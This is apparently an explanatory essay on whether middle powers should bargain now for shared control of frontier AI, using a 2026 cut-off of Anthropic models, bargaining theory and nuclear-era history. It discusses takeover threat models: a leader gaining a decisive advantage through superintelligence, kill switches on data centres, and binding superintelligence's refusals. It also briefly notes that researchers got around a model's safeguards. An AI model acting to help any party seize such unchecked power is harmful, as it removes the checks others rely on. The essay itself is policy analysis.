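# Demanding shared control from AI leaders while others still have leverage

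## The argument and the situation it addresses

A handful of companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable AI systems, and most other countries depend on buying access to them. Some strategists argue that governments and organisations that depend on this access should use their current bargaining power to get a share in the control of AI, through votes, joint custody of trained models and rights of inspection, rather than settle for promises about how the eventual winner of the AI race will treat them. They argue for acting now because a country or company that no longer needs anyone's help can break its promises with few consequences. This worry became more concrete in June 2026, when the US government cut its allies off, without notice, from the two most capable models of the American company Anthropic.

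### The cut-off of June 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company kept it from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their code before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including firms in power, water, healthcare and communications. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a *Financial Times* list of the countries, which includes France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. The European Union also received an offer of access after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed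 signals* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, built on the same system. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, while Fable 5 was available to everyone and had heavy safeguards against misuse for hacking.

Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. It barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users. Its older models remained available. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied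 that weaker models, including competitors', could find the same software flaws.

Allied governments then found that they had to appeal to Washington rather than the company. Downing Street asked the White House for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026); the EU also took its case to the White House. At the G7 summit the following week, the Indian prime minister Narendra Modi called for broad access to American models, and the French president Emmanuel Macron said his side would not buy models from companies if "overnight, you can just flip the switch", according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

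US organisations regained access first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of them (around 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). On 30 June the department withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on Mythos access for its international partners when the controls ended, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

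Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, takes the terms of the settlement from a letter by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company fell short. Anthropic also promised designated US agencies expanded early access to its most advanced models before release. Washington thus gained more say over the company's models. None of the reported terms gives foreign governments anything, including a right to notice before the next cut-off.

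The episode shows that access is a permission, and that someone other than the party granting it may be able to withdraw it. Anthropic wanted its foreign partners to have Mythos, but even if it had promised them uninterrupted service in writing, it would have had to break that promise on the evening of 12 June. The episode does not show a leader turning on its dependants, since the stated motive was security, Americans also lost access, and the interruption ended within 18 days.

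The political reaction was loud and mostly about independence. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes politicians in France, Finland, Germany and Britain. Many of the reactions centred on Mistral, the French developer whose models trail the American ones. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might raise American leverage for a while but would push allies to depend less on American AI later. The politicians asked for either access to the leader's systems or systems of their own, whereas the strategists propose a share in the control of the leader's systems.

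### The parties and the technology

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold what the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Models are trained and run in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips. Customers of the leading American companies ordinarily never receive the weights. They send a request over the internet to a data centre that the company owns or rents, and it sends back an answer. Anthropic could therefore shut out users on every continent in one evening without having to recall anything. If a French hospital group had held its own copy of the weights and the chips to run them, its continued use might have broken US law, but Anthropic could not have stopped it remotely.

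The leading companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, operate under a home government, and in 2026 that relationship was strained. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that in February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and that in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in June at the government's request. "The leader" can therefore mean a state or a company, and the difference matters because Anthropic, though a leading company, was the weaker party against Washington in June.

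China is the United States' near-peer rival. Clemens Fuest, head of the German ifo Institute, put the American share of global AI infrastructure at 75%, China's at 15% and Europe's below 5%, DW reported. Avi Parrack, writing for Forethought in October 2026, put the American lead over China higher, at about nine times the AI computing power. China has its own reasons to fear an American win. It also supplies AI and buys chips, which gives third countries an alternative if Washington refuses them.

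Those third countries are the middle powers, which Anton Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* defines as most advanced economies other than the United States and China. He also includes India, so "advanced or large" is closer to how he uses the term. The category is loose. Taiwan makes advanced chips, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines chip factories need. The chips and the machines are both chokepoints, meaning inputs that few suppliers make and that take years to replace. Many other middle powers only buy the finished product.

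An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do most AI research. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to very advanced AI, describes it in ECPS's *Tom Davidson* as a feedback loop that could compress decades of technological development into years. This matters for bargaining because it could turn a modest lead into a large one. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival. If the developer's research then speeds up tenfold and the rival's does not, the developer makes five years of progress at the old pace in six months.

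Such a lead might turn into a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that its holder can get its way against everyone else and keep that position. People usually assume this would come with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Stefan Torges argues in a November 2026 essay for Forethought that unconstrained control over sufficiently powerful AI could give this advantage to one person or a small group, not just a country.

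### The argument in five premises

With those terms in place, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. A leader may come to need no one else. AI could supply the labour, research and military strength for which it now relies on allies, customers and suppliers.
2. Its promises would then rest on its goodwill, because nobody could make it pay for breaking them. (Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem.)
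3. Others can still impose costs on the leader today, by withholding chips, markets, sites for data centres or diplomatic support. The size of the cost they can credibly impose, or of the benefit they can withhold, is their leverage.
4. That power is shrinking, and the window in which it can still win a concession will close. On the podcast High Variance, Leicht discussed why the time left to act may be a few years rather than decades.
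5. Some changes in control made today would still bind later. These are structural concessions: they take effect now, others can check them now, and the leader would find them hard to undo.

Therefore weaker parties should demand those changes now, and should not accept promises in their place.

The first premise is only that the bad case could happen, which is enough for the argument, just as people insure houses that will probably not burn down. But how much to give up for protection depends on how likely the bad case is, and informed people disagree widely about that. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, which Winter-Levy (2026) wrote with two co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, ties the likelihood to how fast the best systems improve and how far they stay ahead of cheap alternatives. Its "Chokepoint World" scenario, in which the United States has both the motive and the means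 to ration its best AI, arises only if progress is fast and the gap is large. Sandra Wachter of Oxford, who spoke to Nolan after the cut-off, doubted that an all-out race was worthwhile if the gap came to a few percentage points. If she is right about the gap, a country that loses access to the best model loses rather little.

The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which is in tension with the first. The more completely a leader outgrows everyone else, the more arrangements it can undo. A state that could ignore its allies' armies could presumably also expel their inspectors, or build a new model to replace one whose keys they hold. So the argument works best in a middle range, where the leader becomes strong enough to resist ordinary pressure but not strong enough, or not soon enough, to undo the concessions it has already made. A concession might also help earlier, by slowing the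 leader's escape from dependence on others.

The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that making the demand does not leave the weaker party worse off. This could be false, because a leader might respond to a threat to withhold chips by hurrying to replace the supplier.

### Who has made the argument

Davidson gives the fullest version of the argument in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, which appeared as a forum post under his name and in Forethought's newsletter. Forethought's site index dates the newsletter version's last change to 27 May 2026, so it was published at least 16 days before the cut-off. Davidson does not number his premises, but the piece contains all five. He thinks US companies will likely develop superintelligence, and imagines the United States producing 99% of world output as a result. But he also says it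 is unclear which country will get there first, and he thinks the United States needs its allies to beat China.

Davidson's plan has two stages. In the first, middle powers keep as much economic and military power as they can. They insist on buying frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American firms, with comparable access for their armed forces, and offer data centres, investment and diplomatic support in return. They also threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, which Davidson concedes is far outside what politicians would now consider. He recognises that the United States could agree to trade access for chips, then change its mind once it has superintelligence. He therefore proposes demanding kill switches on American data centres, so that allies could destroy them if Washington withdrew access.

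The second stage is a fallback in which middle powers would demand that superintelligence refuse to help the United States crush them. Davidson admits this would be difficult, because the refusal would bind only if the US government could not get round it by retraining the system, switching it off, building a stronger one or sending in the army. He compares checking such an arrangement to predicting who would win a civil war. He still wants middle powers to start pushing, because the longer they wait, the further ahead the United States will be.

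Others share the diagnosis but ask for less than shared control. In *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht forecast in May 2026 that security fears, scarce computing power and US government involvement would make access to the best models selective, about a month before it happened. He proposes that allies host data centres on favourable terms in exchange for contractual guarantees of access. The host could cut the electricity if the company broke the agreement, but would have no say in what the company builds or how the company's government uses it. The Carnegie paper likewise recommends finding leverage at chokepoints, mainly to avoid being cut off, and judges such leverage valuable in almost every technological future.

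*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* is more pessimistic, judging middle powers largely unable to stop a superpower on their own. It calls the strategy of joining one side and hoping it wins the "Vassal's Wager". For the strategy to work, the patron would have to avoid a ruinous war, reach superintelligence first, and keep control of it. Some readers of Davidson thought his plan came too close to that wager. One half-seriously called it collaborationism and argued that middle powers should instead use their leverage to seek a long ban on human-level AI. Davidson does include a pause among the things to demand, but he expects Washington to refuse if the risk of losing control of the AI looks low. He regards any pause as temporary because he assumes someone will eventually build superintelligence.

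## Why promises lose force when power shifts

The claim that a leader's promises end up depending on its goodwill comes from research on war. Wars destroy lives and wealth, so two governments could usually both do better by agreeing to roughly the division that a war would produce, without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to do this even when both are thinking clearly. In his example, two parties can split $100 by agreement, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus the $20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

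Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might fail to reach such a deal. Each may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and have reason to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both can see a deal that beats fighting, but one of them will later have the motive and the power to break it, and no court or police force can stop it.

Nobody has to be malicious for this to happen. In Fearon's model, each government understands the other's motives perfectly, and both want to avoid the costs of war. But one of them is about to become stronger, and once it has, it will ask for more because the other side's chances in a fight will be worse. The declining side may fight now, even if it expects no attack, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, as Fearon puts it.

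His main illustration is Europe before 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could in principle have promised never to press so hard in the Balkans that it endangered Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia would have been drawn into a more aggressive policy whatever its leaders intended earlier, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon thinks the promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. (He does not think that fear of Russia caused the war by itself, only that it made Berlin readier to risk one.)

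In AI, the leader is the rising side and the weaker party is the declining one. The problem comes from the direction and speed of the change, so it arises even though the weaker party may always have been smaller. It also matters whether the leader is a state or a company. A company is subject to courts, so a customer can sue it for breach of contract. That protection lasts only as long as the company's home government wants the contract kept, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

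### How fast is too fast

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be before bargaining fails. In his general model, two sides divide a pie of fixed size in every period. Either side can stop bargaining and use force, which locks in a payoff for that side but destroys some of the pie. Powell finds the same structure in models of coups, civil wars and political parties that tie up a policy so that their successors cannot change it, so "force" need not mean war. Cutting off an AI leader's chip supply would also fit, since it hurts both sides but may secure something for the side that does it.

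The rising side wants to persuade the declining side not to use force while force still works. It can offer at most the whole of today's pie, plus a share of future pies. But its offer of future shares has a ceiling. Next period it will be able to secure a larger amount by force, and nobody will believe that it would settle for less than that amount. So it can credibly promise only what would be left over. If today's pie and the leftovers together are worth less than what the declining side can get by force right now, no offer is good enough. Powell writes the condition as

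δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what the rising side and the declining side can each secure by force, B is the total value of all the pies, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the two sides care about the next period compared with this one. The left-hand side is how much the rising side's power grows in one period. The right-hand side is the gain from peace, which is what remains after each side receives what it could have taken by force. When power grows by more than the gain from peace, bargaining breaks down.

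The condition is easy to calculate when states are patient and military strength shifts in a single jump. If fighting destroys a fifth of what is at stake, bargaining fails when the rising side's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points. The same increase spread over several rounds might leave room for a deal in each round. If fighting destroys half of what is at stake, even a jump from certain defeat to certain victory for the rising side is not enough to make the declining side fight. So a weaker party whose leverage is very painful to use, perhaps because its own hospitals and banks run on the leader's models, may rationally do nothing while that leverage disappears.

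An intelligence explosion would be a large, fast shift of the kind Powell describes. It may also be harder to bargain over than the shifts in his model, where the total to be divided stays fixed. Most of the wealth an AI leader could share does not exist yet, so the leader has relatively little to hand over now in place of a promise to share later.

### Yielding step by step

Two sides sometimes bargain over something that is itself a source of power. Territory is the usual example, because land can hold factories, recruits or a good defensive position. A government that gives up land will be weaker in the next negotiation, so one might expect it to fight over the first inch.

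In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) found that it usually would not. In his model, one state proposes a division of territory in each round, and the other either accepts or goes to war. The odds in that war depend on how much land each held in the round before. The proposing state demands as much as it can while leaving the other side no worse off accepting than fighting. Accepting gives the other side a period of peace on its remaining land but a weaker position in the next round. So it accepts, the odds shift a little, and the proposing state makes another demand. Fearon calls this by its established name, "salami tactics".

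How far the slicing goes depends on how much a little more land changes the military odds. If it changes them little, the two sides settle into a rough balance. If it changes them a lot, the side that started with less can lose nearly everything, or even everything, without a war. Near the end it has to choose between a war it will almost certainly lose and quietly giving up its independence, and the war would be worse.

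AI could well be a case in which each concession makes a lot of difference, because customers, revenue and computing power help a leader build its next model, which in turn strengthens its bargaining position. A government might host the leader's data centres without conditions one year and drop its own chip programme another, each time in return for a further period of access. Each decision could be sensible at the time, and the government could still end up with nothing to bargain with.

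The peaceful outcome in Fearon's model depends on power changing smoothly. If one more concession, such as land on the far side of a mountain range or a river, would cause a sudden jump in the other side's power, the side that has to concede may prefer to fight. In Fearon's version, even a tiny jump can lead to war if the states care enough about the future. Powell shows that this result comes from a technical assumption that makes the losses from war negligible in the long run. If war destroys a fixed share of what is at stake, the jump has to be fairly large to lead to war (again 25 percentage points if the share is a fifth).

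The Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939 comes close to a real example of this problem. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to commit to stopping at the islands may have helped cause a war that both governments wanted to avoid.

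### Handing over power instead of promising money

The closest thing in this literature to the case for shared control comes from the history of voting. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, ask why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. Buying off the poor with occasional payments would have cost less. (The paper is among those that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cites in its scientific background to that year's economics prize, which went to its two authors and Simon Johnson.)

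In their model, a rich elite governs and a poor majority has no vote. The poor can organise a revolution only occasionally, with a fixed probability in each period. When they can, the elite can either pay them or give them the vote. The elite has no reason to go on paying once the danger has passed, and the poor know this in advance. If revolution becomes possible in one year out of five, a promise of payments is worth one payment now and about one every five years after that. With the vote, the poor majority sets the tax rate every year. So if the opportunity for revolution comes rarely enough, promised payments will not prevent one, and the elite extends the franchise.

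When the poor are well organised and can threaten revolution often, the elite can promise them payments instead of giving them the vote. The promise is believable because the elite would soon face another threat if it stopped paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state without extending the franchise, while Britain and France extended it. A supplier of chipmaking machines that expected to remain irreplaceable for thirty years would be in a position like that of the German socialists, and could reasonably accept promises and renegotiate them from time to time. The advice to demand shared control is for parties that will soon lose their leverage.

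As evidence that elites thought this way, Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced electoral reform to the British parliament in 1831: "The Principal of my reform is to prevent the necessity of revolution." They accept that changing values, competition between elite factions and pressure from the middle class also contributed, but argue that fear of revolution was the main factor in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

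The weak point in applying this argument elsewhere is its assumption that nobody can take the vote away again. Acemoglu and Robinson defend the assumption by arguing that excluding people is difficult once political parties have formed. Yet in their own account of France, universal male suffrage arrived after the revolution of 1848, new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in 1851. French workers could at least revolt again later, but a weaker party that has permanently lost its leverage over an AI leader would have no second chance, so it needs an arrangement that can survive without outside help. In the model, a partial extension of the vote that leaves the poor in the minority also has no value, because the elite could still outvote them.

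Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state whose future strength frightens others does not give up some of that strength now. He extends the standard model so that two states can bargain over military resources as well as territory. In this model, war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. Giving up resources today limits what the rising state can demand later, so the other state does not have to rely on promises alone. Chadefaux gives the example of Choiseul, an eighteenth-century French foreign minister who kept the French navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack.

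Chadefaux also explains when this fails. A state cannot hand over some kinds of strength, such as experience and knowledge. Others, such as a country's first nuclear weapon, cannot be divided, so a state may be able to give up only too much or too little. Giving up ships does not stop the economic growth that will pay for more ships. A rising state that cares less about the future than its rival does may also refuse to give up enough today. All of these problems apply to AI, and growth is probably the most serious, since a leader that shares custody of one model can still train a better one.

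### A worked example

Invented numbers help show what a structural concession has to achieve. Suppose a weaker party can make the leader lose 40 today by withholding something the leader needs. In exchange for cooperation now, the leader promises the weaker party 30 once the AI is built. The leader is better off giving up 30 than losing 40, so it is sincere when it makes the offer.

Then power shifts, and the weaker party can now inflict a loss of only 5. The leader would also lose 5 in reputation by breaking its promise. It can either keep the promise and give up 30 or break it and lose 10, so it breaks it. Any promise of up to 10 would have been safe, but a promise of 30 always depended on the leader's goodwill.

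The promise holds only if the leader would lose at least 30 by breaking it. Leverage and reputation account for 10 of that loss. The other 20 must come from some control that the weaker party obtained before the shift and that still works after it. Suppose this control is a veto over something the leader values at 40, and the leader has some chance of getting around it.

| Situation when payment is due | Cost of breaking the promise | Does a promise of 30 hold? |
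|---|---|---|
| Power has not shifted | 40 + 5 = 45 | Yes |
| Power has shifted, no veto | 5 + 5 = 10 | No |
| Power has shifted, veto always works | 5 + 5 + 40 = 50 | Yes |
| Power has shifted, leader bypasses the veto half the time | 5 + 5 + 20 = 30 | Just |
| Power has shifted, leader bypasses the veto 60% of the time | 5 + 5 + 16 = 26 | No |

So an imperfect control can be good enough, but a fairly small improvement in the leader's ability to get around the veto can cross a threshold and make it useless. The example assumes that the losses simply add together and that the leader calmly weighs average outcomes, though real leaders may be more cautious or more reckless.

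Whether the leader keeps its promise also depends on the figures after the shift, which nobody knows when the deal is made. If AI gives the leader so many alternatives that what the others can veto is worth only 20 to it, the veto has to work every time. If the leader promised a share of its AI income rather than a fixed sum, success raises both the payment and the temptation to default. If the payment were 60 instead of 30, the others' control would have to cost the leader 50 to deter default, so even a veto worth 40 that never failed would be too weak.

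### What a leader can do to be believed

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look at the problem from the leader's side. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". They worry that frightened adversaries might start a preventive war, but an ally deciding whether to trust an American promise faces much the same problem.

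Promises can lose force in two ways. In the power shift problem, the leading country's behaviour today is poor evidence of how it will behave when other countries can no longer constrain it, and a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial once AI has made that country enormously rich. In the type shift problem, the leader's intentions change. Game theorists call a player's hidden preferences its "type" and usually assume that the type stays fixed. But governments lose elections, so a restrained president who makes a sincere promise can be replaced by an aggressive successor, and even the same officials may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

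Patell and Guest add the type shift to a simple model. A rival can fight now and take a sure loss, or wait and risk a much larger one if the leader turns aggressive. If the rival would lose 20 by fighting now and 100 if the leader turned aggressive later, it will wait only if it puts the chance of aggression at 20% or less. Above that level, it will fight even if a promise perfectly reveals the leader's present intentions.

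The usual remedy for distrust is a costly signal, an action so expensive that someone who was bluffing would not take it. Patell and Guest go through four kinds:

- tying hands, where the leader pays only if it breaks its word, as when a public pledge puts its reputation at stake;
- sunk costs, which it pays now whatever it does later;
- installment costs, which it pays later whatever it does;
- reducible costs, which it pays now and recovers by behaving well, as with assets that a third party holds in escrow.

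Sunk costs don't show that a leader is restrained, even though a government that spends a fortune on reassurance seems serious. Suppose the leader would lose 20 if its rival attacked, and domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would spend up to 20 on reassurance to avoid the attack. An aggressive leader would spend up to 70, because it would avoid the attack and also get to dominate everyone afterwards. The aggressive leader will therefore pay any bill that the restrained one will, so the payment doesn't reveal which kind of leader made it. Installment costs have the same flaw. A leader that gave every middle power a billion dollars' worth of computing time tomorrow would show that it wanted them quiet, which is true of both kinds of leader.

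Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because the leader incurs a penalty, or fails to recover what it spent, only if it misbehaves. In Patell and Guest's basic models, these do not reveal to the rival which kind of leader it faces either. But if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination, an aggressive leader behaves as well as a restrained one, so the rival no longer needs to know. The veto in the worked example has the same effect, and it also helps with the type shift problem because it still binds after the people who agreed to it have left office.

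It is hard to make the penalty for breaking a promise large enough. Patell and Guest discuss escrow, including chips housed in a country that the United States does not control. They expect the sums that politicians would accept today to do little to restrain a country with powerful AI. Such a country might also take the assets back by force. Patell and Guest call escrow and similar mechanisms speculative, and think the United States is very unlikely to agree to them today.

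### Two reasons for less pessimism

Patell and Guest doubt that a leader could ever break a promise without some harm to its reputation, but they think that harm is probably too small to make a promise credible by itself. A country with a huge lead in AI could outgrow its rivals peacefully and be admired for it, and it would lose that admiration if it chose to rule them as a tyrant. But other countries normally punish a cheat by treating it worse in later dealings, and a leader that no longer needs those dealings has little to fear. Voters at home may not object to a broken promise if the victim is an adversary and their own country gains. They might object more if the victim were an ally, so reputation could protect Canada or Japan better than China. The worked example's value of 5 for reputation is arguably too low, but reputation would have to be worth 25 to the leader for the promise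 of 30 to be credible without a veto.

Uncertainty also makes reassurance easier. The problem is hardest when everyone knows the leader will gain a decisive advantage and will want to abuse it. Patell and Guest point out that a real rival may doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get it, and that the United States would abuse it. If the rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance of all three is 12.5%. That is below the 20% at which the rival in the earlier example would fight, so modest gestures of restraint may be enough to keep it from attacking.

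Keeping a rival from attacking is easier than making a weaker party safe, though. A country that would lose 100 if the leader trampled it, and faces a 12.5% chance of that, still has an average loss of 12.5. It should be willing to give up nearly that much for a control that removes the danger. Uncertainty reduces how much a weaker party should give up for shared control, but it does not make a promise more binding in the one case in eight where the country would need it. The control may not have to be permanent, however. Patell and Guest note that rivals may expect to catch up eventually, in which case the leader's commitments need to hold only until they do.

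## What happened when weaker parties bargained before a shift in power

If the theory is right, a promise made before a shift in power will fail afterwards unless the weaker party still has some way to enforce it. Nuclear weapons offer the closest historical test. The United States was the only country that had them for four years, and other governments bargained with it both before and after it got them.

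### Britain and the bomb

In the summer of 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic research. A committee of its scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible and might take as little as two years. In October President Roosevelt wrote to Winston Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill did not answer until December. He said he was willing to collaborate, but the programmes stayed separate. British officials worried that the Americans might not keep the research secret, and that Britain might face the Soviet Union alone if the Americans went home after the war.

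The British lead disappeared within a year. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering research was "a dwindling asset". The historian Andrew Brown uses that phrase to explain what followed. Anderson wanted a merger while Britain still had something to contribute, but the Americans had already decided they could manage without much British help. At the end of 1942 Roosevelt restricted what the British could see. Britain retaliated by keeping its scientists at home, and the Americans then stopped sharing anything. After estimating that a British bomb would require about 20,000 workers, and that a reactor alone could take up to five years, British officials decided to ask the Americans again.

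Britain still had a little leverage, because the American project's managers thought that a few British scientists would speed up parts of the work. The result was the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, which Churchill later read out to Parliament (Hansard, 1954). Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing information to anyone else. A committee of Americans, British and Canadians would oversee the joint project. In return, Churchill let President Roosevelt decide what commercial benefit Britain could draw from the work after the war. A year later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

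On paper, Britain had a veto over the use of the bomb and a promise which the United States could not cancel alone. The veto came into play once, in July 1945, when the British representative on the joint committee consented to the use of the bomb against Japan, so Britain never tested whether a refusal would have stopped the United States.

The promise of collaboration lasted less than two years. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how it failed. In November 1945 Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt, signed a statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation". The new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, then asked for help with a plutonium reactor. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him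 it meant more. Attlee complained that the Americans were much happier to cooperate on uranium supplies, which benefited them, than on work that would benefit Britain. In August 1946 Truman signed the McMahon Act, which made it illegal to share atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain.

The shift in power may not explain all of this. Congress did not know about the wartime agreements. Someone had misfiled the American copy of the Hyde Park document among a naval aide's papers, and the general who ran the American project doubted that the photocopy the British supplied was genuine. Churchill told Parliament that Senator McMahon, who wrote the Act, had later told him there would have been no such law "if we had seen this agreement". Attlee answered that the Truman administration had known about the agreement and that it was not his job to inform the Senate.

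McMahon may have been right about information sharing, but publicity would probably not have saved the veto. When members of the congressional committee on atomic energy learned of the veto in May 1947, they were furious and pressed Truman to get rid of it. This was also a type shift of the kind Patell and Guest describe, since Roosevelt, who had agreed to the veto, was dead, and his successor faced a Congress that had never accepted it.

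### Uranium and the end of the veto

Britain did have leverage over the Americans through its share of the uranium supply. Most of the uranium came from the Belgian Congo, and an interim deal in July 1946 split new ore equally between the two countries. By late 1947 Britain had stockpiled about 3,200 tons, far more than it could use, while the American bomb programme was running short.

The Americans set out to get the ore and cancel the veto in one negotiation. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records a November 1947 meeting at which officials explained these aims to two leading senators. One of them, Arthur Vandenberg, said that if Britain did not agree he would propose conditions on its long-term aid. Britain's economy badly needed that aid, which was to come through the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe.

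The British negotiators arrived under instructions not to ship any uranium, according to *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948), a report to Congress on the talks. They went home halfway through to consult and came back ready to agree. The January 1948 settlement, called the modus vivendi, ended the Quebec Agreement, including its veto. The United States got all of the Congo's production for two years and most of Britain's spare stock. Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, on terms that Lovett called "heavily loaded in our favor".

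The veto took effect as soon as the two leaders signed, but it was hardly a structural concession. Britain had no custody of the bombs, no part in the chain of command and no way to delay a mission, so an American president could have ignored the veto by giving an order. The veto had some political weight, or the Americans would not have bothered to negotiate it away. But it had that weight because they were reluctant to break a formal commitment to an ally, and a structural concession is supposed to work without that kind of goodwill.

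The uranium was different because it was in Britain, so the Americans had to bargain for it. Britain still gained little, because refusing to ship the uranium would have endangered the aid it depended on and weakened the American arsenal that protected it from the Soviet Union. The leverage was also temporary, since the Americans expected new methods to reduce their need for imported ore. A country that supplies AI chips or hosts data centres could be in a similar position if its economy and defence depend on the leader.

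Britain kept the knowledge its scientists had gained on the joint project. In January 1947 ministers decided to build a British bomb, and Britain tested one in 1952. Cooperation did not resume at once, and Hansard records Churchill admitting in 1954 that Britain had "no means but friendly persuasion" of getting American atomic secrets. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design in November 1957, and in 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act and the two governments signed a new agreement on sharing nuclear technology. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 had made Washington keener on scientific help from allies, so British success was probably not the only cause. Still, Britain regained access when it had something to trade again, after its old rights had failed to restore it.

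Britain would certainly have had more to offer in 1941, but a deal made then might not have lasted. Its own experts already thought that the full-scale plants would have to be in the United States, where a later Congress could have cut Britain off, as it did in 1946. To get something that lasted, Britain would have needed to ask for something like a production plant on Canadian soil or a fixed share of the bomb material as it was produced. An early promise of partnership would have been worth more than a late one only if Britain had used the time to learn faster.

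### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to put atomic energy under international control. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, was offering to give it up.

The Baruch Plan grew out of a report by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report proposed an international authority that would do advanced atomic work itself, because an agency that only carried out inspections would not know enough to recognise a threat. The proposal relied on openness more than immediate punishment. Baruch added penalties for violators that no country could veto. This mattered a great deal to the Soviet Union, whose Security Council veto was its main protection against an American majority.

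The two sides disagreed most about what should happen first. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that under Baruch's plan the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, taking each step only after a further stage of international control was working. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed disarmament before control. His draft would have required the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021).

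Both sides faced a commitment problem. If inspection came first, the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and laboratories and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and then trust them to disarm. If disarmament came first, the Americans would have to destroy their bombs and then trust Stalin to let the inspectors in.

Splitting the exchange into stages is a common remedy, because each side risks only a little at a time. It was of limited use here because the early steps would have been much riskier for the Soviet Union than for the United States. The Americans could have kept bombs for protection until the last stage, but the Soviet Union could not have made its secret sites secret again once inspectors had seen them. Even after destroying every bomb, the Americans would still have known how to build more, and Chadefaux says knowledge is one of the kinds of strength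 that a state cannot hand over.

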